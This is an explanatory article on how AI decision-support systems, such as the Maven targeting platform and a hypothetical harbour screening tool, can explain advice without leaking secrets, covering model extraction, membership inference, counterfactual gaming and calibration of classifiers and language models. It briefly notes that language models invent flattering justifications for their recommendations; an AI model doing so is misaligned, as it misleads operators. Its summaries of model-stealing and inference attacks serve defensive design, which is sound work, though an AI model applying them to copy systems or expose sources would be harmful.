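# How AI decision support can explain its advice to operators without exposing sensitive details

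## What does it mean to explain advice without showing how it was produced?

Decision support is software that gives a person, the operator, an assessment or recommendation, which they may accept or reject. The operator might be an intelligence analyst studying satellite pictures, a customs officer choosing which containers to open, a network defender with a queue of alerts, or a commander picking targets. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) reviewed mostly American military systems and found governments and vendors proposing them for situational awareness (mapping forces, spotting odd ship movements), planning (pairing a target with a weapon, arranging resupply) and prediction (early warning of war, forecasts of political unrest). Their review excludes systems such as missile guidance, where no human uses the output to make a decision.

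An operator who doubts a piece of advice will usually want to see how the software produced it. In secret or contested work, showing this can compromise operational security, which means keeping from an adversary the information that would help it evade, deceive or attack an operation. A full explanation contains a lot of such information. It may point to a source, such as an informant or a tapped radio link, or reveal the smallest boat that a coastal radar can detect. A smuggler who learns the detection rules can avoid triggering them. The model may also need protection, particularly if its developers trained it on secret data. Designers therefore consider showing the operator a shorter, less specific explanation, usually a probability and a sentence or two of general reasons.

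Civilian agencies faced this problem before the present wave of AI. US Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs an Automated Targeting System. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Automated Targeting System* (2017) describes it as a decision support tool that compares data on travellers, cargo and conveyances with law-enforcement and intelligence records. For sea cargo, according to an older report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the system applies weighted rules and sorts the resulting score into low, medium or high risk. Port officers decide what to do based partly on the score. Publishing this general description does little harm, but the specific rules and weights would be useful to a smuggler.

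### Maven and the accept button

The most prominent current example is the Maven Smart System, the US Defense Department's main software platform for intelligence and targeting, built largely by Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, describes what a user sees. Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone video, and each one appears on screen in a yellow box. The user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the forces that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. In 2024, the system behind this display drew on 179 separate data sources at the command responsible for the Middle East, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter whose book on the programme appeared in 2026.

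The number of Maven Smart System users grew from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Each new user sees whatever the screen displays, so this growth makes it riskier to put sensitive details there.

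These users may not understand much of what they approve. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators at a hearing, "We follow the law and humans make decisions" (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). But in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first, came round, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the machine had flagged each target. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a congressional hearing in September where witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to secure human control.

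The approval may also matter more than it used to. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the system's builders counted six points in the decision loop where a human took part. With Maven, computers were replacing the human at three of them and reducing the human to a supervisor at a fourth, though a commander still made the final decision to strike. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024. More recently, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026), based on conversations with the company, reported that parts of the software can run automatically until an operator approves a target, after which the system links sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval over a phone or tablet link.

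These reports need some caution, because the clicking targeter is one person described by one journalist, whose work is also behind the 179 sources and the six decision points. CSIS is more favourable and holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but its main evidence is that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. That is an impressive gain in productivity, but it does not show how often the 20 catch a wrong label. Outsiders cannot work this out either, since the number of strikes that Maven's algorithms have aided remains classified, as Shabibi (2026) points out in *Maven's dawn*. Manson attributes the loss of checking to speed, and an operator with a few seconds per target could not study how the advice was produced even if the screen showed it. Secrecy is a second obstacle, which would remain even if operators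 had more time.

### Four things to put on a screen

Suppose a harbour authority runs a system that scores arriving vessels for contraband. Five vessels in a hundred carry some. The system gives one vessel a score of 70%, and an officer has to decide whether to inspect it. The case is invented but close enough to the customs system to be realistic. The officer's screen could show any of the following, alone or together.

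| What the system shows | What the officer might read |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Inspect this vessel. |
| Probability | 70% likely to carry contraband. |
| Abstract rationale | The route and the paperwork are unusual for the declared cargo. |
| Mechanism | The transponder went silent for six hours off a certain headland, which adds 18 points; coastal radar showed a second boat alongside; a contact at the port of loading named the ship. |

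The mechanism behind a piece of advice is the data sources, features, weights, thresholds and rules that produced it. An abstract rationale is a short statement of the kinds of reasons behind the advice, without the mechanism or the raw evidence. The rationale is not guaranteed to reflect the mechanism. Probasco and colleagues warn that large language models make up justifications for their recommendations, and that these tend to match what the user expects to hear. They cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. An operator who cannot see the mechanism cannot directly check whether the rationale reflects it or was invented.

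Guidance on good communication, written with the operator in mind, can also move a display from the second row of the table towards the fourth. Instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", Probasco and colleagues prefer a statement that unrest followed within a given number of weeks in 90% of past cases where indicators X, Y and Z were present. This is clearly better for the operator, because it bases the figure on past cases, but it also names the indicators. An adversary who learned them could suppress them, or stage them to draw forces to the wrong place, and Probasco and colleagues note that some adversaries are practised at deception.

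### What the officer can do with 70%

Say that an inspection costs 2 units in staff time and delay, whether or not anything turns up, and that a missed shipment costs 5. Assume too that an inspection always finds contraband if it is there. Write *p* for the probability that the vessel carries some. Letting it pass then costs 5*p* on average and inspecting it costs 2, so inspection pays when

5*p* > 2, that is, when *p* > 2/5 = 40%.

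At a 70% chance of contraband, letting the vessel go costs 3.5 units on average, more than the 2 units an inspection costs, so the officer should inspect. If she knows only that 5% of arrivals carry contraband, letting a vessel go costs 0.25 units on average, so she should let it go. Without any scores, inspecting every vessel would cost 200 units per hundred arrivals, while inspecting none would cost 25. The system is worth having because it identifies the few vessels worth inspecting.

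The threshold is the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a miss, and both can change overnight. One morning half the crew is ill, and an inspection would pull people off a passenger ferry. If that raises the cost of an inspection from 2 to 4, the threshold rises to 80% and the same vessel should pass. A week later the police warn that a shipment of weapons is on its way. If a miss now costs 20 and an inspection costs 2 again, the threshold drops to 10%, and vessels that would have passed before are worth inspecting. Nobody has entered these changes into the system, but the officer can allow for them in her head if she has the probability.

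She cannot do this with a bare recommendation. If the software prints "inspect" for every vessel above 40%, she can't distinguish a vessel at 41% from one at 95%, so on the morning with the sick crew she can't tell which to drop. The customs categories of low, medium and high help somewhat, but somebody else has still chosen the cut-off points to suit somebody else's priorities. All of this assumes that the 70% is calibrated, meaning that about seven in ten vessels with that score carry contraband, which a harbour can establish only by measuring how many do.

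### Following advice and refusing it

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, the officer searches a vessel that the system correctly flagged for contraband, but waves through one flagged only because a clerk mistyped its tonnage. Automation bias is following wrong advice because it came from a machine, as when the officer searches a ferry she has known for twenty years even though she can see that the software has confused it with another ship. Algorithm aversion is rejecting sound advice for the same reason, as when she ignores a well-founded 70% estimate that she would have acted on if it had come from a colleague.

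Both definitions depend on the operator's reason for accepting or rejecting advice, and field anecdotes seldom include that reason. Manson told Hendrix that when the first Maven algorithms reached Somalia, the markings flickered on and off and picked up everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using them. Dropping the tool was reasonable because it was poor, though it looks like aversion. Later an algorithm picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom no human had noticed. An analyst who refused on principle to look at that detection would have shown real aversion. The targeter clicking "accept" is just as hard to classify. If the suggestions were right, he was relying on them appropriately. To call it automation bias, one would have to know that some were wrong and that he accepted them because they came from the machine.

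Reliance on a probability has to be judged over many decisions. Three in ten of the vessels rated at 70% are clean, but at the costs given above the officer was still correct to inspect them. Advice may also be right about less than the operator assumes. Shabibi recounts a US raid in Syria in 2019 during which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. The survivor says that they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. Maven was right that there was a vehicle, but the detection did not establish who was in it.

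### The details that would settle it

Suppose the vessel's score is again 70%, the costs are again 2 and 5, and the officer knows that the vessel made a detour for engine repairs. Whether she should still inspect it depends on how much of the 70% came from the detour. The evidence as a whole raised the probability of contraband from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to 70% (7 to 3), multiplying the odds by about 44. If the detour contributed a factor of 10, independently of the rest, she should remove that factor because she has an innocent explanation for the detour. That leaves odds of 7 to 30, or about 19%, which is well under the 40% threshold, so she should let the vessel go. If the score instead rests entirely on an informant's tip, the engine repairs are irrelevant, the 70% stands, and she should inspect.

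The screen shows the same number in both cases, but the correct decisions are opposite. An abstract rationale helps somewhat. If it mentions an unusual route, the officer knows that the detour affected the score, but not whether its weight was a factor of 10 or 1.5. With 1.5 she should still inspect, because the probability would be about 61%. To decide, she needs to know the weight or that there is an informant. A smuggler who knew the weight could plan a voyage that keeps the score below the threshold, and one who learned of the informant could do more harm. Explaining advice in such settings is difficult mainly because the details that would let an operator check it are often the ones the organisation must protect.

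The organisation also cannot just decide that operators should not check. DHS's *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an entry in its 2025 inventory of AI uses, requires an officer to review and verify a border tool's output by hand and forbids acting on that output alone. The demand for checking is stronger in war. Lyngaas writes that commanders or their advisers have to know where their intelligence comes from, whether or not AI has curated it. Gary Corn, a former military lawyer, says that after a mistaken strike, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on that intelligence and on the output of any AI system involved.

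Some checks rely on information that may not seem secret but could still help smugglers. The officer could ask whether anyone ever tested the system on small fishing boats or in fog, and Probasco and colleagues want developers to establish limits of that kind and tell users about them. But if smugglers learned that the system works poorly in fog, they could use fog to avoid detection.

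## What does each kind of explanation give away?

A harbour that tells its officers about the fog problem, or shows them anything else on the screen, has to consider who else might find out. Leakage is what an outsider could learn from the system's outputs about its mechanism, data or capability. It depends as much on how the outsider gets an explanation as on what the explanation contains.

### Who might see it

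A corrupt harbour officer sees whatever the screen shows and can look up other vessels. A partner organisation, such as a neighbouring country's coastguard, may receive part of the advice under a sharing agreement and guard it less carefully. Someone who photographs a screen or steals a log gets a fixed set of explanations and can't request more. The captain of a screened vessel sees only whether officers came aboard, but a smuggling ring with thirty boats can combine what its captains see.

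*SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations and sorts them by how the attacker obtains the explanation. Often the attacker submits a record and the system returns an explanation. An attacker may also reconstruct an explanation from predictions alone, so switching explanations off does not prevent this attack. Or the attacker may steal an explanation that the system gave to someone else. Query limits do not protect a log of past explanations from theft, so the log needs encryption, short retention and access controls.

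Insiders can alter explanations as well as read them. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, surveys attacks that change an explanation without changing the prediction. Most of these attacks require knowledge of the model's internals, which developers and malicious insiders have but a captain does not.

Most attacks on secrecy assume something like a commercial web service, where anyone with an account can submit thousands of invented records and keep the answers. An operator's console is usually more restrictive. The harbour officer uses her own login and gets scores for real vessels that arrive, and a burst of odd requests would stand out. The published success rates therefore probably overstate the danger at her console. They are more realistic for a planning tool that lets users enter hypothetical cases, because such a tool works much like a web service.

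Limiting queries is not a reliable defence, though. *XposedMIA* (Hamdache, Oksuz and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on training data that needs one query per target, after a calibration step with as few as 30 records. The attacker must already know which of those records the developers used for training. Unlike a random thief, a partner organisation that had supplied some of the training data would know this.

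### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it raised or lowered the score, like the 18 points for the silent transponder. Several methods calculate these numbers. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when an input changes slightly. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the case and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input to every possible combination of the other inputs.

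These numbers can give away the rule itself. If the model is a weighted sum, its gradient is the complete list of weights, so an attacker can copy them from a single explanation. More complicated models reveal less per explanation, but explanations can still greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Oksuz and colleagues review an experiment by Milli and colleagues in which a copy of a network that reads handwritten digits reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient explanations, compared with 1,000 queries when the attacker saw only the network's answers.

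Attributions can also reveal details of the case they explain. In another study from that review, Luo and colleagues sent their own records to commercial services to learn how inputs relate to SHAP values, then used another person's SHAP report to reconstruct that person's private inputs. The method works even if the person's record was not in the training data. In the harbour, a stolen attribution might let someone estimate a radar measurement that never appeared on the screen. Deleting a sensitive line may not be enough either, because other features can correlate with the deleted information. Duddu and Boutet could infer race or sex from explanations this way, even when the model had never received those attributes. Someone might detect an informant's tips in the same way if the tips mostly concern one type of ship.

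Attackers may also target the training data. In membership inference, an attacker who has a record tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. If the model belongs to an intelligence agency, confirming that it was could reveal that the agency had been watching a particular ship. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, were the first to study at length whether explanations make this easier. Half of their test records came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

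Gradient explanations can reveal whether a record was in the model's training data. One proposed reason is that training tends to push the decision boundary, the line between cases the model flags and cases it passes, away from the training records. Attributions vary more from one feature to the next near the boundary, so a record whose attributions vary little is more likely to come from the training data. The effect is modest. *On the antagonism of explainability and privacy* (Müssener, Suntaxi and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of up to 60% for an attack that uses this variation to identify training records. The attack fails on data with few features, where training records are about as likely as others to lie near the boundary.

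Shokri and colleagues found that explanations computed from altered copies of a case resist the attack better. They attribute this to the use of unrealistic inputs, which can make an explanation less faithful to the model. LIME is one of these methods, but Hamdache and colleagues use its simple formula to estimate how far a record lies from the boundary, and report attack success rates of up to 0.95. That is their best result rather than a typical one, but it shows that a method that resisted one attack may fail against another.

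Developers can reduce what attributions reveal by clipping large values, masking some features and adding noise. Oksuz and colleagues report in *DeepLeak* (2026) that such measures cut membership leakage by between 46.5% and 95% and reduced the explanations' usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. However, protection against one attack does not extend to others. In a different study, slightly distorting the explanations changed the accuracy of a copied model by less than one percentage point.

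### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

A counterfactual states a small change that would have altered the outcome, such as "This vessel would have passed if its transponder had been silent for less than four hours." An officer can use this to check the advice quickly, but a smuggler can use it as an instruction for getting past the system. Counterfactuals also make the model easier to copy, because each one marks a point near the decision boundary. In work by Aïvodji and colleagues, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, a copy built from 1,000 queries agreed with the original about 93% of the time on census data. Offering several different counterfactuals helps users see their options, but it also improved the copies.

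Showing similar past cases is riskier for the data, because the explanation consists of records. Shokri and colleagues tested a method that explains a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. When records had many features, an attacker could reconstruct almost the entire training set. Unusual records were at particular risk because they influence many predictions, and in secret work those may well be the ones worth hiding.

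Müssener and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They ran membership attacks on two public datasets, one on heart disease and one on income, using three versions of each dataset and three kinds of model. The baseline was again 50%.

| Explanation under attack | Accuracy of membership inference | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest past cases | 100% in every scenario | One explanation |
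| Counterfactuals from DiCE | Above 60% in every scenario | Repeated explanations |
| SHAP values | "High" in every scenario | One explanation and a plot of SHAP values for the whole training set |

The abstract also lists LIME, but the experiments do not cover it. The 100% follows from the design, because a record in the training data is its own nearest neighbour and the system displays it. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, did badly partly because it drew them from real training records. A system that invented its counterfactuals would not be open to this attack. The SHAP result assumes access to a plot that an officer would have no reason to see, so it applies more to an insider on the development team than to a captured screen.

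These numbers do not support a fixed ranking of explanations from safe to dangerous, and Oksuz and colleagues argue against making one. In one study they review, an attack based on the distance to a counterfactual correctly identified about 5% of the training records in a credit dataset, while wrongly identifying 1% of the other records as training records. The attack did little better than chance with several other datasets and methods, so a harbour would have to test its own system.

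### Probabilities, rounding and verbal bands

A probability looks harmless next to a list of weights, but a precise one can give away the weights too. A common type of model, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability *p*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

If a model has *n* features, each exact probability it returns gives someone who knows the inputs one equation in *n* + 1 unknowns, which are the weights and the constant. With 20 features, 21 answers are normally enough to solve for them all. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used this idea, and a related method for decision trees, against models they had set up on Amazon and BigML. Between 650 and 4,013 queries produced copies that matched the originals on every input they tested.

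A smuggler with a copy of the model can test voyages in private until one scores low. The copy need not be very good. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues that used copies agreeing with the original about 80% of the time to design inputs that fooled it.

An obvious protection is to round the numbers the system returns. Amazon was returning 16 significant digits, far more than any officer could use. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to their equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did much better than one that used only the predicted label. Rounding protected decision trees better, and three or four decimal places were often enough to seriously hinder the attack.

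Later work on neural networks is less encouraging. *ES Attack* (2020) found that rounding to two decimals (whole percentages) did not hinder any of the copying attacks it tested, and the best copies became slightly more accurate. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack without stopping it, probably because rounding errors partly cancel out over many answers. Rounding therefore helps most when there are few answers, and it gives the operator less accurate figures.

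Verbal bands such as "unlikely" or "very likely" are a coarser form of rounding. They hide differences within a band, but an observer learns where a cut-off lies if a small change to a voyage moves it from one band to another. Tramèr and colleagues did not test verbal bands, but their closest experiments used models that returned only labels. Copying simple two-outcome models took 827 queries on average for over 99% agreement, and copying models with several possible labels took about 26,000 for over 99.9%.

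If the harbour handles 50 vessels a day, it would generate 827 answers in 17 days and 26,000 in 520 days. Someone watching ordinary arrivals would need longer, because the experimenters chose inputs close to the boundary and a watcher can't choose which vessels arrive. A ring using its own boats would need hundreds of voyages. A stolen log is a more serious threat because one year of it holds over 18,000 answers, but the thief would also need the matching inputs.

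Rounding the probability does not protect anything else on the screen. Oksuz and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues attacked a system that added noise to its probabilities but left its feature attributions unchanged. Given one training record and one outside record, the attack would still have ranked the training record higher about 87% of the time. Probabilities also have uses other than copying. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) cites earlier work that used confidence scores to reconstruct sensitive inputs.

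### Abstract rationales

An abstract rationale such as "the route and the paperwork are unusual" contains no weights, thresholds or records, so it is much less useful for the attacks above. But it discloses that the system examines routes and paperwork. Someone who collects many rationales could notice which voyages trigger which phrase and gradually work out the rule behind it. They could also learn from missing phrases. If no rationale for a fishing boat ever mentions radar, the radar may be unable to detect fishing boats.

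How much this matters in practice is unknown. The 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues review cover gradients, attributions, counterfactuals and similar numerical or structured outputs, but not short written rationales, and they describe attacks on text explanations as little studied. In *A Survey of Privacy-Preserving Model Explanations*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2024) expect more detailed explanations to carry more risk, which would favour abstract ones. Oksuz and colleagues argue more narrowly that detail is dangerous when it preserves the particular quantity an attack needs. On either view, a rationale without numbers should make copying harder.

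An abstract explanation in plain language can still reveal a secret. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) notes that the content of an explanation may expose confidential information even without an attack. For example, "A person at the port of loading reported this ship" omits the person's name but could still get someone killed.

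### A ceiling on information per answer

One way to compare displays is to count the different answers each can give. An answer with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Suppose the harbour's rule has 20 weights, each with 65,536 possible values, or 16 bits. The whole rule then takes 320 bits to write down, and an attacker needs at least that many to be certain of recovering it, whatever its weights are.

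| What the system shows | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Fewest answers that could give 320 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect or pass | 2 | 1 | 320 |
| One of seven verbal bands | 7 | 2.8 | 114 |
| Two reasons from a list of eight | 28 | 4.8 | 67 |
| A whole percentage, 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.7 | 49 |
| A ranking of 20 features | 20! ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 | 6 |

The last row shows why attributions worry security staff more than probabilities do. Even without the attribution scores, a ranking of 20 features can carry nine times as much information as a percentage.

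These figures are upper limits, which an answer reaches only if all its possible values are equally likely. Real answers carry less information. If the system recommends inspection for 5% of vessels, each recommendation carries about 0.29 bits on average, because an outsider could usually have guessed it. Much of the remaining information is about the vessel rather than the rule, and some is useless to anyone who lacks the inputs.

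The information revealed by separate answers adds up, although a second answer about an identical voyage adds nothing. A thousand answers given as whole percentages could carry up to about 6,700 bits, about twenty times the number needed to specify the rule. An organisation will miss this if it judges its display one screen at a time, or if it gives each partner a different small piece without asking whether the partners talk to each other.

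Bits also measure the amount of information, not the harm it does. If 50 people work at the port of loading, identifying the informant among them takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, which is less than the most a single whole-number percentage can reveal. A harbour could still reasonably prefer showing thousands of percentages to showing one sentence that identifies the informant.

### When people know the rule

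People change their behaviour once they learn how a system judges them. Computer scientists study this under the name "strategic classification", which comes from a 2016 paper by Hardt and colleagues. This research provides the usual argument for secrecy, but it also shows where secrecy backfires.

Suppose the harbour inspects every vessel whose transponder was silent for more than four hours. Among a hundred arrivals, five smugglers went silent for six hours to meet another boat, and five honest fishing crews did the same to hide a good fishing ground from rivals. An inspection costs 2 units and a missed shipment 5, as before. If the rule is secret, the harbour inspects all ten vessels and finds the contraband, at a total cost of 20 units.

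Now the harbour publishes the rule, and the honest crews leave their transponders on. If the smugglers need at least four hours for the transfer, the harbour inspects only their five vessels and loses 10 units, which is 10 fewer than under secrecy because it no longer inspects honest vessels. If they can do the transfer in three hours, no vessel breaks the rule, all five shipments get through and the harbour loses 25 units. So publishing the rule helps when the warning sign is easy for honest crews to avoid but hard for smugglers, and hurts when smugglers can avoid it easily.

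Secrecy can also cause errors because people who don't know the rule try to guess it from what happened to others, and some guess wrong. Ghalme and colleagues showed in 2021 that a system designed for people who know the rule can make more mistakes when people have to guess it, and called the difference the price of opacity. Cohen and colleagues found in 2024 that disclosing only part of a rule can improve accuracy by helping the people who should pass without helping those who should not.

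The harbour could try something similar by announcing that long silences attract attention without stating the four-hour threshold. This would tell honest crews all they need to know without giving smugglers the number they need. The benefit would fade if smugglers discovered the number by trial, or if officers kept mentioning it when explaining to captains why they had boarded.

### The accuracy record

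A harbour that explains nothing about individual vessels can still reveal sensitive details by publishing how well its screening system works. Suppose the system detects 90% of contraband shipments on container ships and 30% on fishing boats. If four-fifths of contraband shipments travel on container ships, it detects 78% overall. Publishing only the 78% would probably deter smugglers. With the breakdown, a smuggler could switch from container ships to fishing boats and raise the chance of getting through from 10% to 70%. But an officer who gets a low score for a fishing boat needs the same breakdown to know that the score is weak evidence that the boat is clean.

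## How can a system state a probability that matches its record?

An officer who sees a low score for a fishing boat needs to know how often boats with that score have turned out to carry contraband. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the stated events occur. Write *P* for the probability on the screen and *Y* = 1 for a vessel that carries contraband. The system is perfectly calibrated if

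Pr(*Y* = 1 | *P* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that it shows.

If a system is calibrated, one in ten of the vessels it rates at 10% carries contraband. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration the same way for a classifier's confidence in its own answers. The paper notes that a finite number of cases can't establish calibration exactly, so testers group similar scores and compare each group's average score with how often the predicted outcome occurred.

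Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate vessels with contraband from vessels without it. A common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen vessel with contraband has a higher probability than a randomly chosen vessel without it, with ties counting half. Random probabilities give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### A worked comparison

Suppose that 1,000 vessels arrive and 50 carry contraband. The system sorts them into a top group of 30 vessels, of which 21 carry contraband, a middle group of 120, of which 12 do, and a bottom group of 850, of which 17 do. Two scores summarise how good its probabilities are. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities *p*ᵢ and the outcomes *y*ᵢ, coded 0 or 1:

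Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)².

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the stated probability and the observed share in each group *b*, weighted by the group's size *n*:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) × |observed share in *b* − mean stated probability in *b*|.

The table compares three displays for the same vessels. As before, an inspection costs 2 units and a missed shipment costs 5, so the officer inspects every vessel rated above 40%.

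| Shown for the top, middle and bottom groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5%, 5% | 0 | 0.048 | 0.50 | 250 |
| 70%, 10%, 2% | 0 | 0.034 | 0.79 | 205 |
| 95%, 50%, 2% | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.79 | 385 |

A system that shows 5% for every vessel is perfectly calibrated, because 5% of vessels do carry contraband, but it is useless for choosing between them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*: a model that always gives its overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero. The overconfident display ranks the vessels as well as the calibrated one, but its inflated 50% leads officers to inspect 120 vessels that aren't worth inspecting, and the harbour does worse than if it inspected none.

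Both faults raise the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities. In a group with stated probability *p* and observed share *r*, it equals (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*). The first term penalizes miscalibration, and the second shrinks as *r* approaches 0 or 1. A low score can still be misleading when the event is rare. The useless display scores 0.048, which looks excellent but is worse than the 0.034 that the system could have achieved.

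ECE has a similar weakness, because large groups dominate the average. If only 31% of the vessels rated 70% carried contraband and the other groups were accurate, the ECE would be just 0.012, even though the 70% rating, which prompts inspections, would be badly wrong. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which would be 0.39 here. Both measures depend on how testers group the predictions.

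### Correcting raw scores

Classifiers often produce overconfident scores. Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer image classifier on a dataset with 100 categories and measured an ECE of 16.5%. They reduced it to 1.3% with temperature scaling, which adjusts all scores with a single number, the temperature *T*. For a yes-or-no question, the classifier produces a raw score *z*, called a logit, and converts it into a probability with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). The correction works as follows:

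1. Train the classifier and then leave its weights alone.
2. Collect held-out cases, meaning cases with known outcomes that played no part in training.
3. Choose a trial value of *T*, divide every held-out *z* by it, and convert the results into probabilities.
4. For each case, take the probability assigned to what actually happened and compute its negative logarithm. Average these values, and adjust *T* until the average is as low as possible.
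5. Use this *T* for every new case.

For example, a raw score of 2.94 corresponds to 95%. If *T* is 2, the corrected score is 1.47 and the officer sees 81%. Temperature scaling can make the displayed probabilities match the system's record more closely, but dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order. Discrimination therefore stays the same, and the correction can't help the system find more smugglers.

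Temperature scaling is less suited to a harbour, where the event is rare. With *T* above 1, it pulls every probability towards 50%, so a raw 5% can become 19%. If the system consistently overstates the risk, the harbour needs an older method, Platt scaling, which computes σ(*az* + *b*) and can use *b* to lower every score. More flexible corrections need more data. When Guo and colleagues fitted a correction with thousands of parameters to the same image classifier, its ECE rose from 16.5% to 25.5% because the correction had fitted chance patterns in the held-out cases.

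All these methods assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier work in which accuracy and calibration both worsened when the data changed.

### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

A language model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the model has to answer a question with "yes" or "no", developers can read off those probabilities. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses this method to check an answer the model has already given. It asks the model whether the answer is correct and computes

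confidence = Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no)).

Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, and written-out reasoning can distort them. If the model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the next token is almost certain to be C, however poor the argument was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The two methods were similarly calibrated, though stated confidence was often slightly better.

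Stated confidence is simpler to obtain because the user just asks the model how sure it is. But the reply is generated text like any other. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which differs from learning how often they are right. Consistent with this, Michael and colleagues found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their confidence statements on one test, much as people do. For reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the figure was 61%.

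A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, using gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. In mathematics, the confidence stated with a single answer had an AUROC of 0.71. Agreement between two answers did about as well, and averaging the agreement score with stated confidence raised the AUROC to 0.84. The gains were smaller in other subjects, and in law the combined score reached only 0.65. AUROC measures only how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, so a harbour would still have to calibrate the combined score before showing it as a probability.

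Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Asking models from different companies helps only partly, because they tend to fail on the same questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found this pattern in six leading models.

### How well language models are calibrated

Across the 11 models that Michael and colleagues tested, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their overconfidence grew with difficulty. In one test, each model guessed a person's age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. For a margin of one year, the average stated probability was 34%, but 10% of guesses were that close. When the margin was 20 years, the average stated probability rose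 to 81%, below the 92% of guesses that fell within it.

Reasoning models did much better than chat models on this test. Their ECE averaged 0.04, compared with 0.15 for chat models, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48. So a stated confidence can be informative even though the model generates it as text.

Newer models vary a great deal. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, arithmetic, exact wording in books, and facts that a model could hardly know. Some of the results were:

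| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 |

Guessing among four options and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. More reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5 up to the standard setting, but the small difference between standard and high is within the variation between runs. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

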